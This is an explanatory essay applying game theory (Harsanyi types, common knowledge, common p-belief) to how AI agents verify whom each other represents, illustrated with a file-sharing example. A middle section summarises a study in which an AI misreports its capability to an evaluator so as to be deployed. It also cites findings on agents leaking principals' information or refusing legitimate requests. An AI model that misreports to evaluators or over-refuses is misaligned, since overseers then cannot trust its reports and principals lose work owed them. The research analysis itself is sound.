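# How AI agents can agree on whom each of them works for: common knowledge and shared priors

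## What the agents must agree on

An AI agent is a program, today usually run on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation with little supervision. Some of these tasks bring it into contact with other agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent that process a patient's claim. If neither can verify whom the other represents, an outsider's agent can pose as the hospital and submit false claims, or the insurer's agent may reject honest ones. Each agent needs to find out whom the other works for. Often it also needs to know that the other has found out whom it works for. Philosophers and game theorists have studied this second part of the problem since the 1960s under the name of common knowledge.

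In a simpler case, two agents, A and B, each hold a confidential file that the other could use. They may or may not act for the same company. Each must decide whether to share its file or withhold it, without seeing what the other decides. If they act for the same company and both share, each gets 10. An agent that shares loses 20 if the other withholds or acts for someone else. An agent that withholds gets 0. A's payoffs are as follows, and B's are symmetric.

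| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares, same company | 10 | −20 |
| A shares, different companies | −20 | −20 |
| A withholds | 0 | 0 |

Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B acts for the same company and also shares. On average, sharing brings A 10q − 20(1 − q) = 30q − 20, which is negative when q is below 2/3, so A should share only if q is at least 2/3. This threshold depends only on the stakes, because it equals the possible loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, here 20/30. If the loss were 90 instead of 20, the threshold would be 0.9.

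An agent's principal is the party on whose behalf it acts, a term from the law of agency. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, apply it to a user whose objectives, instructions, authority or resources an assistant should represent or act upon. For A and B, the principal is a company. B's choice also depends on its aims and its beliefs, including its beliefs about A. The economist Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called all such private information a player's type. Each player knows its own type but generally doesn't know the others' types. One possible type of B acts for A's company and is nearly sure that A does too. Another type has the same principal and aims but thinks there is only an even chance that A is a colleague, so it will withhold.

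A's prior is the probability it assigns to a claim before it sees a piece of evidence, and its posterior is the probability it assigns afterwards. Suppose half of the agents that contact A belong to its company, so its prior for "same principal" is 1/2. B then mentions the internal name of a project. If agents from the company mention the name 90% of the time, and outside agents, which may have learned it from a leak, mention it 30% of the time, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

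A's posterior of 0.75 is above 2/3, but A should still hesitate, because even a colleague's agent might not share. If A thinks that a colleague's agent would share with probability 0.8, then q is only 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and sharing loses 2 on average. A would need that probability to be at least 8/9 before sharing. Even if A were certain about the principal, it would need the probability to be at least 2/3.

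### Who runs an agent, who authorised it and whom it serves

To say that B "works for" a company can mean that the company runs B, that it authorised what B is now doing, or that B's conduct in fact serves its interests. One of these can easily be true without the others. For example, two rival firms may rent their agents, A and B, from the same vendor. A cannot learn whether sharing with B is safe from a check that traces both agents to that vendor.

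Responsibility for an agent also differs from permission to act. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right. In the paper's example, an owner named Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, and she can revoke this right early if the agent misbehaves. An agent may therefore belong to the right person but have no current permission for a particular act.

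South and colleagues make a related distinction between authentication, which confirms an identity, and authorisation, which determines what that identity may do. B may be a genuine company agent that is allowed to book travel but not to receive the file. Even the identity is often unclear at present, because many agents impersonate their users in ways that outside services cannot detect, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). The paper proposes an access token (a digital pass) that names both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that uses it.

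It is harder to check whether an agent serves its principal well than whether it is authorised. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for people, takes two separate duties from agency law. The duty of loyalty forbids an agent to bind its principal to terms worse than the principal's limit, and the duty of obedience forbids binding steps beyond the authority granted. An agent can stay within its authority and still reveal its principal's bargaining position. *Loyal Agents* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training, because the usual aims of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty do not teach a model how to guard a principal's strategic interests. An honest and useful answer to the other side can therefore harm the principal. An agent can also fail its principal when there is no opponent. It may misunderstand what the principal meant from the start, as *When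 Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out, and the principal cannot look directly at the agent's internal state to find out.

An agent that has the right principal and appears loyal can still leak information. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) gave 13 language models private instructions from a principal, then had a counterparty press them for information and concessions. Nine of the models failed their principal in at most 19.5% of runs. Three failed in at least 53.6%, mostly by refusing legitimate requests. On new test items, the group with the lower failure rate leaked information in 18% of runs, while the group that refused too much leaked in 1%. These rates are a poor guide to how often a colleague's agent would leak in ordinary work, because the conversations were designed to extract secrets and language models judged the harm. Li also works at Pine AI, a company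 that sells such agents.

This matters to A because a valid credential (a signed digital statement about B) is mainly evidence of identity and authority, while the loss of 20 depends on where the file ends up. Suppose A is certain that B's principal is its own company but assigns only a 0.85 probability to B keeping the file inside the company, and that A loses the same 20 if the file leaks. Then A should share only if B shares with a probability of at least about 0.78, independently of the risk of a leak.

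### From a fact that both know to common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think she is the only one who knows. Once a student mentions it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

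The difference can change what A and B do. Suppose they act for the same company, and its directory has privately sent each of them a note saying so. Both now know that they have the same principal. But notes sometimes get lost, and each agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the other having received one. An agent without a note assigns a probability of at most 1/2 to a shared principal, so it withholds. Even if B shares whenever it has a note, A's expected payoff from sharing is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A therefore withholds, B withholds for the same reason, and each forgoes 10 even though both know that they have the same principal.

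Now suppose A receives a receipt for B's note, so A knows that B knows. B will share only if it is confident that A has a note too, which requires a receipt for A's note. If A assigns a probability of 0.6 to B having that receipt, A's estimate of q is again at most 0.6.

At the next level, A learns that B has its receipt, so A knows that B knows that A knows. But B may not know that A received a receipt, and without one A would withhold, as the step before last showed for any agent that has only its note. B will therefore withhold unless it has learned of A's receipt, and A puts the probability that B has learned of it at 0.6. The doubt is now one level higher but no smaller. As long as that probability stays at 0.6, no finite number of messages of this kind makes sharing worthwhile.

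Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how large the doubt is. If each agent had assigned probability 0.9 to the other having a note, and had expected the other to share whenever it had one, sharing on the same basis would have had an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Agents can therefore sometimes act on less than common knowledge. Common p-belief, which replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least p", measures how far short of common knowledge they are.

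*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives a finite test for common knowledge, even though common knowledge involves an endless chain of agents knowing what each other know. The test starts a list with the true state of the world. It then adds every state that A or B, given its own information, cannot tell from one already on the list, and repeats this step until there are no new states to add. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state on the final list.

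Two agents with the same prior can know each other's posteriors and still differ. Aumann's counterexample shows this for A and B if the event is that they have the same principal. There are four equally likely states, and the agents have the same principal only in states 1 and 4. A knows only whether the state is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4. B knows only whether the state is 4. If the true state is 1, A's posterior for a shared principal is 1/2 and B's is 1/3, and each agent can work out the other's. But B cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 A could not rule out state 4, where B's posterior would be 1. Both agents therefore know B's posterior, but it is not common knowledge, so the two posteriors can differ.

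Public statements can close such gaps. *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) retells an old puzzle about a hundred children with muddy foreheads, each of whom can see every forehead but her own. However often the teacher asks those who know they are muddy to stand, nobody does. Then the teacher announces that at least one child is muddy, which every child already knew, and at the hundredth request after that they all stand. In a version with two children, each reasons that if her own forehead were clean, the other would see no mud, conclude from the announcement that she herself was muddy, and stand at the first request. Since neither stands then, both know they are muddy and stand at the second.

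Common knowledge of a shared principal would still not settle what A and B do. If each expects the other to withhold, each does best by withholding, since an agent that shares alone loses 20. The economist Thomas Schelling described the same difficulty for a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go where the other will go, which depends on where the other expects the first to go, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that each would have a decisive reason to follow a plan if it were common knowledge that both would follow it. A and B must therefore also agree on the plan to share.

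The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), to explain how people coordinate. He later regretted the name, because his account doesn't guarantee that what people commonly "know" is true. In 1976 Aumann gave the mathematical treatment that economists adopted. Harsanyi had taken a different approach to the regress of expectations in three papers of 1967–68, replacing it with a set of types and a single probability distribution over them.

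For A and B, these ideas give a sequence of tasks. The agents, or the people who design them, first describe the types that each agent might have, then work out from the payoffs how much shared belief the exchange needs. Next, each agent checks the other's credentials. Both sides must also come to know the result of the checks, and the example of the lost notes shows that this takes more than a successful check by each. Agents from different makers may have different priors, and whether they should start from a common one is disputed. If their priors differ, they may need to exchange estimates until the estimates agree. Because A's belief may be about B's belief about A, someone also has to establish that this circularity is harmless and contains no contradiction. The final task is to test whether the agents actually hold the shared belief and act on it.

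## Describing whom each agent might work for

A needs more than a list of the companies B might work for, because B also acts on its beliefs about A, including what B thinks A believes about B. Game theorists call the full series of beliefs about beliefs a belief hierarchy. The first level of A's hierarchy contains its probabilities for who B's principal is, and the second contains its probabilities for what B believes about A's principal. The levels continue without end, so nobody can write them all out.

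### A list of types drawn by chance

Harsanyi's types replace the whole series of beliefs about beliefs. Each type has a set of probabilities over the other player's types, and these are enough to work out every level. To find what A thinks B believes, one looks at the types of B that A considers possible and the probabilities they have over A's types. Those types of A have their own probabilities over B's types, which give the next level, and so on.

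In Harsanyi's model, a lottery then draws the players' types. Each player learns only part of the result, but all players know the lottery's probabilities. Lecture notes titled *Bayesian Games* describe this as adding nature as an extra player. Uncertainty about the other player's costs or aims becomes uncertainty about a move that nature has already made, and game theory could already handle hidden moves.

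The example of directory notes that sometimes get lost fits this form. Suppose A and B work for the same company with probability 0.55. This consists of 0.45 that both have a note, 0.05 that only A does, and 0.05 that only B does. With the remaining probability of 0.45, they work for different companies and neither has a note. Each agent then has two types, one with a note and one without. If A has a note, it assigns probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 to B having one too.

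A strategy for B gives an action for every type of B, including types that chance did not draw, because A cannot tell which one it has met. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player does as well as it can by its own probabilities, given the strategies of the others. In symbols, type t of A chooses the action a that maximises

Σ p(t′ | t) · u(a, s(t′), t, t′),

where the sum runs over B's types t′, p(t′ | t) is the probability that t assigns to t′, s(t′) is the action of t′, and u is A's payoff.

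In the example, "share if you have a note, otherwise withhold" is such an equilibrium. An agent with a note expects 7 from sharing, as in the earlier calculation. An agent without one assigns probability 0.1 to the other having a note, so it expects −17 from sharing. "Never share" is also an equilibrium. If the lottery instead gives probability 0.3 to both having a note, 0.2 to only A, 0.2 to only B and 0.3 to neither, an agent with a note assigns probability 0.6 to the other having one. As in the earlier example, that is too low for sharing, so only "never share" is still an equilibrium.

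The method seems to require that both agents know the list and what each type has learned. Liang (2022) points out in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* that this requirement is weaker than it looks, because the modeller can turn an agent's doubts about these things into further states. If A does not know whether B has read the directory, the modeller splits each state into one in which B has read it and one in which B has not. A cannot tell the two apart, so the longer list covers A's doubt.

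### One mistaken belief in the file-sharing example

Suppose A and B serve the same company, and each is right about the other's principal, but A wrongly believes that B thinks A works for a rival. Five types are enough to describe this. The real agents are Doubting A and Trusting B, and the other three types exist only in somebody's beliefs. Every type is certain whom it faces. This is certainty rather than knowledge because the belief may be false.

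| Type | Principal | Certain that it faces | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubting A (real) | the company | Suspicious B | withholds |
| Trusting A | the company | Trusting B | shares if it expects Trusting B to share |
| Rival A | a rival | Suspicious B | withholds |
| Trusting B (real) | the company | Trusting A | shares if it expects Trusting A to share |
| Suspicious B | the company | Rival A | withholds |

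Suspicious B is certain that it faces a rival's agent, and sharing with a rival always loses 20, so it withholds. Doubting A is certain that it faces Suspicious B, so it withholds too, although it has no doubt about B's principal. Trusting A and Trusting B are certain of each other, and they can either both share or both withhold in equilibrium. If the trusting types share, the real B shares, the real A withholds, and B loses 20 to a colleague.

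Small changes in the beliefs change the result. If the real B knew of A's mistake, it would expect A to withhold and would withhold too, so both would get 0. If the real A were unsure whether it faced Trusting B or Suspicious B, it would share as long as it gave Trusting B a probability of at least 2/3, provided Trusting B shares.

The table works as a list of types, but it has no common prior, meaning that no single lottery could have produced the beliefs in it. Doubting A rules out meeting Trusting B, and Suspicious B rules out meeting Doubting A. A lottery that produced both agents' beliefs would therefore have to give Doubting A a probability of zero, but Doubting A is the agent actually present.

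### Whether one list can hold every belief

A designer whose type space leaves out a belief that B holds may predict the wrong action. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that for a given set of basic facts, such as who works for whom, there is a universal type space that contains every coherent belief hierarchy about them. Its types correspond one-to-one with the probability distributions over the basic facts and the other agents' types. Smaller type spaces, such as the five rows above, correspond to parts of it.

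"Coherent" means that the levels of a hierarchy are consistent with each other. If A assigns 0.75 to B being a colleague, its probabilities for "a colleague that trusts A" and "a colleague that does not" must add up to 0.75. The theorem also assumes that agents know their own beliefs, that coherence is common belief, and that the basic facts form a compact set, but it does not assume a common prior. Any finite list of principals meets the compactness condition.

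The universal space is infinite, so a designer cannot load it into an agent. Its existence shows that working with types excludes no coherent belief about the chosen facts, although Brandenburger and Keisler later proved that completeness fails for a richer language of beliefs. The designer still has to choose the facts, and if B's real principal is not among them, no type in the universal space has that principal.

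### Influence diagrams without a common prior

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) applies these ideas to an AI system that misunderstands its situation. A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, represents a game as a network with nodes for chance events, decisions and payoffs. An arrow into a decision marks something the agent observes before choosing. Ordinary MAIDs assume that all agents share correct beliefs about the game, and the paper drops that assumption.

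In the new version, a model consists of a diagram together with each agent's probabilities over all the models in a set, one of which is true. A coherence condition keeps this circular definition in order. If P_i^S stands for the beliefs that agent i has in model S, the condition is

P_i^S({S′ : P_i^S′ = P_i^S}) = 1.

Each agent knows what it believes, though it may be wrong about everything else. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their diagrams can represent the same situations as game trees with incomplete information and no common prior. A Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best reply to the others, therefore exists whenever there are finitely many models and choices and agents forget nothing they have observed.

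The main example is an evaluation game. An AI system has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability with probability 0.9, and it reports either high or low. A human sees both the true capability and the report, then decides whether to deploy the system. The AI gets a payoff of 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest AI, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying.

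The AI, however, thinks the human is testing for dangerous capabilities. In the AI's model, the human sees only the report and gets a payoff of 1 for deploying a system with low capability and −5 for deploying one with high capability. The AI is certain that this model is correct and that the human shares it. The human is certain of the true model and therefore knows about the AI's mistake.

The AI's obvious plan is to always report low capability. If the human in its model expects this, a low report carries no information, and deploying brings that human 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average, which is better than 0. So the AI expects the human to deploy every time. The real human sees the capability and deploys only when the report is true, which is 90% of the time under this plan.

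As with the five types, there is no common prior. For each agent, a common prior p would have to give each model the average probability that the agent assigns to it across the models, weighted by p. The AI assigns zero to the true model in both models, so p would have to be zero there, but the human is certain of that model. Foxabbott and colleagues cite a result from a textbook by Maschler, Solan and Zamir that situations with a common prior form a set of measure zero among all possible situations. This result describes how rare such situations are among the possibilities, not how often real agents have a common prior, since agents that learned from the same data did not get their beliefs at random.

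### Why an ordinary equilibrium can predict odd behaviour

In a Nash equilibrium of these diagrams, each agent's policy only has to be optimal given that agent's actual beliefs. The real human is certain of the true model, so the equilibrium doesn't constrain what the human would do in the model that the AI imagines. Foxabbott and colleagues give an equilibrium in which the AI always reports low capability and the imagined human acts at random. But the AI thinks that this human is rational and wants to deploy, so it has no reason to expect random behaviour. The equilibrium violates common knowledge of rationality, under which all agents expect each other to choose best replies, expect each other to expect this, and so on.

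This objection is weaker against the Bayesian equilibrium defined above, which requires a best reply from every type, real or imagined. The paper proves that such an equilibrium exists for finite game trees of this kind but sets it aside, because it applies before anyone knows which types are present, and the diagrams begin after that. A designer who fills in a type table can still require a best reply in every row, as in the file-sharing example.

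Even with that requirement, the evaluation game allows opposite predictions. Suppose the AI always reports high capability, and the human in its model deploys only after a high report. Both are choosing best replies, because deploying again gives that human 0.4 on average, a low report never comes, and the AI gets the deployment it wants. The real human would then find the report true, and deploy, only 10% of the time. The figure could be 10% or 90% depending on which equilibrium the AI assumes, and the list of types does not determine that.

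### Reasoning up from a finite depth

Foxabbott and colleagues replace the endless hierarchy with a finite one because people and AI agents may hold only a few levels of belief. At depth 0, an agent treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed, so it faces an ordinary single-agent decision. At depth k, agents give weight to models of depth k − 1 or less. The solution procedure computes the best reply at depth 0, treats it as fixed behaviour at the next depth, and repeats this level by level until it reaches the real agents. Each agent must give some probability to every situation it could meet, because the procedure would not assign it an action in a situation to which it gave zero probability.

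At depth 3, the reasoning in the evaluation game has three steps. First, the AI is assumed to think that the human expects truthful reports and so will deploy only after a low report. Second, the AI therefore always reports low capability. Third, the real human foresees this, checks the report against the true capability, and deploys only if they match. Every agent chooses a best reply to its beliefs, which gives the prediction of 90%.

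The result depends heavily on the starting assumption. If the AI thought that the human expected every report to be the reverse of the truth, the imagined human would deploy after a high report, the AI would always report high capability, and the figure would be 10%. The paper justifies its starting assumption as the default expectation, which is reasonable for a human evaluator, but it does not test what any real AI system expects.

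In the file-sharing example, the effect of the starting point depends on the type. Doubting A withholds at any depth that includes Rival A, because sharing with a rival is always a loss. For Trusting A and Trusting B, whose beliefs refer to each other without end, the starting assumption determines the result at every depth. If the agent at the bottom expects the other to share with a probability above 2/3, it shares, which leads each agent above it to share too. Below 2/3, they all withhold. Agreeing on what to expect by default therefore helps such a pair, while adding depth does not.

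### How many types and how many levels

The number of types grows quickly as the designer includes more facts. In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, Tian (2026) gives an AI agent's private type four parts: its objective, its capabilities, its beliefs and the information it can obtain. With two options for each part and three possible principals, an agent has 48 possible types, and two agents have 2,304 possible combinations of types.

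Tian uses an idea from earlier work by Bergemann, Koh and Morris, that a capable agent can pass for a less capable one but not the reverse. A similar asymmetry can apply to whom an agent works for. For example, an agent can usually hide that it works for a company, but an outsider without the company's signing key cannot produce its signature. Because of these limits, the designer has to allow for fewer kinds of deception.

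A sensible depth is the smallest one at which adding another level would not change any agent's action. A list that recorded only principals and first-level beliefs would not distinguish Doubting A from Trusting A, because both serve the company and both are certain that B does. Someone using it would predict that the real A shares, when it actually withholds. Adding second-level beliefs to the list would distinguish the two.

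With a common prior, the designer needs to specify only one lottery. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968) shows that this lottery is essentially unique whenever one exists. Without a common prior, the designer must supply probabilities for each type separately but can describe mistakes such as Doubting A's. Omitting the common prior is safer for describing a possible misunderstanding, because a common prior can rule out the case the designer is worried about.

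### When the true principal is missing from the list

In practice, designers guess the types another agent might have. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) studies agents that rely on such guesses. Each guessed type is a complete program for the other agent's behaviour, which can be written by an expert or learned from past data. The agent updates the probability of each type by comparing the type's predictions with what the other agent does, then plans its own actions around the types that remain likely.

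If the true type is on the list, stays fixed and starts with a positive probability, the agent's predictions eventually become correct, though it may never learn which type it faces. In one of the paper's examples, the other player has two possible types, and both cooperate as long as the agent does. After a defection, one type turns hostile for good with probability 0.1 in each round, and the other with probability 0.5. Both types behave the same way once hostile, so the agent can predict that behaviour perfectly and still be unsure which type it provoked. A would have the same difficulty telling apart two principals whose agents behave alike.

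The guarantee also fails when the type changes. Suppose one type always plays X, another always plays Y, and the type is drawn at random each round. A standard Bayesian agent that has seen both actions must then assign zero probability to both types. An agent that serves several clients in turn could have this effect on A.

When the true type is missing from the agent's guesses, the result depends on the task. Albrecht and colleagues describe a player that alternates between left and right, and an agent whose task is to match it once. If the agent's guesses are "always right" and "left, right, right, and repeat", it predicts wrongly about half the time but succeeds in the second round, where both guesses are correct. If its only guess is "right, left, and repeat", it expects to succeed in every round but always picks the wrong side, however long it plays. The paper calls such a set of guesses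 critical.

Leaving a principal off the list can mislead A in the same way. Suppose A's list for B contains only "colleague" and "rival", each with a prior of 1/2. As before, colleagues use the project's internal name in 90% of messages and rivals in 30%, and messages are independent. But B actually works for a data broker that has bought a leaked set of company documents, and it uses the name in 95% of messages. After three messages that use the name, A's posterior for "colleague" is 27/28, or about 0.96. If A thinks that a colleague would share with probability 0.8, q is about 0.77, and A shares and loses 20.

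Adding the broker, an outsider with good information, to the list with a prior of 0.1 leaves 0.45 each for the colleague and the rival. The same three messages then raise the posterior for "colleague" to only 0.77, so q is about 0.62 and A withholds, which reverses the earlier decision.

The agent cannot tell from the 0.96 that something is missing. Albrecht and colleagues stress that posteriors measure how likely the listed types are relative to one another, so one type can approach certainty merely because the others fit worse. They therefore add a separate test that runs during the interaction. The agent simulates what its favoured type would have done, scores the real and simulated actions against the type's predictions, and rejects the type if the gap between the scores would be improbable were the type correct. They report high accuracy in simulations with random behaviours, each lasting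 10,000 steps.

A rarely has that many observations of B. The broker's agent uses the project name in 95% of its messages, while a colleague would use it in 90%. An ordinary frequency test at the 1% level would need about 240 messages to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference. A broker that studied the leaked documents more carefully could match the colleague's rate exactly, and then no test of this behaviour would expose it. If an agent keeps rejecting its guesses, the paper suggests that it try a new set of types or use a default plan, such as the one with the best worst case. In the file-sharing example, that plan is to withhold.

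## Deciding how much shared belief the task needs

A designer with a finished list of types can work out what each agent believes at every level, but most tasks depend on only some of those levels. In the example of the lost directory notes, sharing was worthwhile once each agent with a note gave the other a 0.9 chance of having one, even though it was not common knowledge that they shared a principal. The designer needs a way to measure how far short of common knowledge the agents can fall.

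### The test for common p-belief

The usual measure of shared belief is common p-belief, from Monderer and Samet's *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989). An agent p-believes an event if it gives the event a probability of at least p. The event is common p-belief if both agents p-believe it, both p-believe that both p-believe it, and so on without end.

Nobody can check an endless series one level at a time, so Monderer and Samet also gave an equivalent test, which Liang sets out. The designer looks for a p-evident event, meaning one that everyone believes with probability at least p whenever it occurs. A fact is common p-belief if such an event has occurred and everyone p-believes the fact whenever that event occurs.

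In the example of the notes, we can apply the test to the event "both agents have a note". Whenever this event occurs, each agent gives it a probability of 0.9, so it is 0.9-evident. An agent with a note is also certain that the two share a principal, so this fact is common 0.9-belief whenever both have notes. The test covers all the levels of belief because the same step repeats. Each agent gives a probability of 0.9 to both having notes, and in that case both believe the fact, so each agent 0.9-believes that both believe it. This second-level belief also holds whenever both have notes, so each agent 0.9-believes that both hold it, and so on.

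### When an equilibrium survives without common knowledge

An equilibrium is strict if each agent would do worse by changing only its own action. If A and B had common knowledge that they work for the same company, "both share" would be a strict equilibrium, because an agent that withheld would get 0 instead of 10. Monderer and Samet proved that a strict equilibrium survives when common knowledge is only slightly incomplete. *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) presents a version in which the payoffs must be common p-belief for a high enough p, and the prior probability of this must be close to 1. The game then has an equilibrium in which the agents almost always choose the same actions as they would with common knowledge. This result allows the agents to have different priors.

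How high p must be depends on the stakes. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each agent's action is best whenever that agent assigns probability at least p to the others doing their part. "Both share" is 2/3-dominant, since 2/3 is the threshold for sharing. Oyama shows that there is therefore an equilibrium in which both agents share whenever the payoffs are common 2/3-belief. If each agent shares whenever it assigns probability at least 2/3 to the payoffs being common 2/3-belief, then an agent with that belief assigns probability at least 2/3 to the other sharing, so sharing is its best reply.

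The theorem guarantees only that such an equilibrium exists. "Never share" is still an equilibrium, so the agents need a reason to expect the better one. Oyama's version also assumes that the agents who are supposed to share are certain of their own payoffs. An agent with a directory note meets this condition because outsiders never receive notes. An agent that relies on a fallible check does not meet it, so the calculation changes.

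### Two agents that read a register

Suppose two agents start with a prior of 1/2 that they have the same principal. Each separately looks up the other in a register that is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. An agent that reads "same principal" then has a posterior of r that this is true. But sharing is worthwhile only if it is true and the other agent has also read "same principal", which has probability r × r.

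| Accuracy of the register | Probability of a shared principal after reading "same" | Probability that the principal is shared and the other also reads "same" | Expected payoff from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.8 |

"Share if you read 'same', otherwise withhold" is an equilibrium only if the register is right at least 81.6% of the time, which is the square root of 2/3. It is therefore an equilibrium at 90% accuracy but not at 80%. At 80%, each agent is 80% sure that they work for the same principal, and would need to be only 2/3 sure if the other were certain to share with a colleague.

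The ordinary test for common p-belief gives the wrong answer here. At an accuracy of 0.8, an agent that reads "same" assigns probability 0.68 to the other having read "same" too, made up of 0.64 that both are right and 0.04 that both are wrong. The event "both read 'same'" is therefore 0.68-evident, and the shared principal is common 0.68-belief, which is above 2/3. But the 0.04 doesn't help A, because A loses 20 by sharing with another company's agent even if that agent shares too.

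The file exchange needs the fact to be true and the other agent to believe it, both at once. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) describes a stricter measure that captures this, called repeated common p-belief. Both agents must p-believe the fact, both must p-believe that the fact is true and that both p-believe it, and so on. The register reaches only 0.64 on this measure. The paper also shows that if a fact is common p-belief, it is repeated common belief at the level 2p − 1. A designer who uses the ordinary test for this exchange is therefore safe at 5/6, which converts to 2/3 on the stricter measure. This is more cautious than necessary, because a register with an accuracy of 0.9 reaches only 0.82 on the ordinary test and still makes sharing worthwhile.

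The agents do better if they know they are both reading the same entry, because they are then right or wrong together. If the entry is right 80% of the time, each agent can assign a probability of 0.8 to both conditions holding, namely that they share a principal and that the other agent also reads it that way. Sharing then yields 4. A shared entry would be enough even with an accuracy of 0.7, while separate readings with an accuracy of 0.8 are not.

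Morris shows with an abstract example that more information can prevent an exchange that would have taken place without it. The register can do this too. Suppose the prior probability of a shared principal is 0.7. Without a register, both agents can share, and each expects a payoff of 1. Now suppose each agent reads a register that is right 70% of the time. An agent that reads "different" thinks the probability of a shared principal is only 1/2, so it withholds. An agent that reads "same" is about 84% sure that the principal is shared, but only 59% sure that the principal is shared and the other agent also read "same", so it withholds too. Both would be better off if neither looked. But an agreement not to look would be hard to keep, because an agent that looked in secret while the other shared regardless could expect 3.1 instead of 1.

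### Confidence at each level separately

Checking the levels one by one would be easier: A is confident of the fact, A is confident that B is confident of it, A is confident that B is confident that A is, and so on. Morris calls confidence at every level iterated p-belief and shows that it is weaker than common p-belief.

One of his examples has six equally likely states, and the fact is true in states 1, 2 and 3. The first agent can tell all the states apart, except 1 from 2 and 5 from 6. The second knows only whether the state is one of 1, 3 and 4 or one of 2, 5 and 6. Suppose the true state is 3. The second agent assigns probability 2/3 to the fact, which is true in states 1 and 3. It also assigns 2/3 to the first agent being confident that the second is confident of the fact, which is true in states 3 and 4. Every further statement in the chain also gets at least 2/3. But these two statements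 are both true only in state 3, to which the second agent assigns 1/3. The fact is therefore iterated 0.6-belief but not common 0.6-belief.

The gap between iterated belief and common belief can be much larger. Morris proves that, with prior probability close to 1, agents can have iterated belief in a fact at a level of 0.999 but never have common belief in it, even at 0.501. His construction for these numbers needs about 5 × 10^13,213 states, so a designer with a short list of types will not encounter this exact case. For any fixed number of states, a high enough level of iterated belief guarantees common p-belief.

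Economists are still refining these measures. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, propose one that also works when there are too many possible states to list.

### Which tasks need which levels

The number of levels of shared belief a task needs depends on whether an agent's payoff varies with what the other agent does, and on whether it sees the other's choice before making its own.

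| Task | What the agent needs to believe | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| A gives B a file and gains if B is a colleague, whatever B does next | B has the same principal | one |
| B answers after A has shared | A has the same principal | one |
| A shares first and relies on B to answer | B has the same principal and believes that A does | two |
| A admits an error so that B will stop asking about it | B knows that A knows of the error | two or three |
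| A and B share without seeing each other's choice | each expects the other to share for the same reason | common p-belief |

In the first task, A's own check is enough because B's beliefs don't affect the result. If A gains 10 from giving the file to a colleague and loses 20 from giving it to anyone else, then giving the file based on a register that is 80% accurate gains A 4 on average.

Taking turns can replace an endless series of beliefs with a short one. In the earlier example, A had a directory note and a receipt for B's note, but sharing was not worthwhile because B might doubt that A had a note. Now suppose that A shares first and B sees the file before choosing. B knows from its own note that A is a colleague, so B gets 10 by sharing and 0 by withholding. A knows from the receipt that B has a note, so A can count on B to share if A also knows that B understands the payoffs and chooses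 what is best for itself. However, taking turns does not make up for an inaccurate check. If the agents take separate readings with an accuracy of 0.8, the agent that goes first still assigns a probability of only 0.64 to their having the same principal and the other agent's reading matching its own.

Each extra turn can require another level of mutual knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two farmers who could take turns helping each other with their harvests. The first declines to help because she predicts that the second, once helped, would have no reason to return the favour. To predict this, she needs to know only that he is rational and knows the payoffs. In a similar game with four moves, the players need three levels of mutual knowledge of the payoffs and two of each other's rationality, and the first player needs one more level of each.

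In the encyclopedia's example of an admission, a waiter spills gravy on a guest and says that it was his fault. Both already know this, but he says it so that the guest will know that he knows. He then also knows that she knows that he knows, which makes three levels of knowledge. An agent that reports its own mistake may need only these three levels.

When neither agent sees the other's choice, lowering the possible loss can greatly reduce how much common belief they need. Morris uses a result he proved with Atsushi Kajii for two agents with a common prior. If the threshold for acting is below 1/2, an event that is very likely beforehand, such as "both have a note", is also very likely to be common belief at that threshold. For example, if A and B first exchange a less sensitive file, with a loss of 5 and a gain of 10, the threshold is 1/3. If the prior probability that both have notes is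 0.95, the probability that this is common 1/3-belief is at least 0.90. When the threshold is above 1/2, as it is for the original files, an event can be almost certain beforehand and still never be common belief at that level.

### Doubts at remote levels

A designer who checks only the first few levels can still be wrong about agents that reason without limit. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) studies rationalizable actions. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the others, provided the others also choose only actions that pass this test. If A and B have common knowledge of a shared principal, both sharing and withholding are rationalizable.

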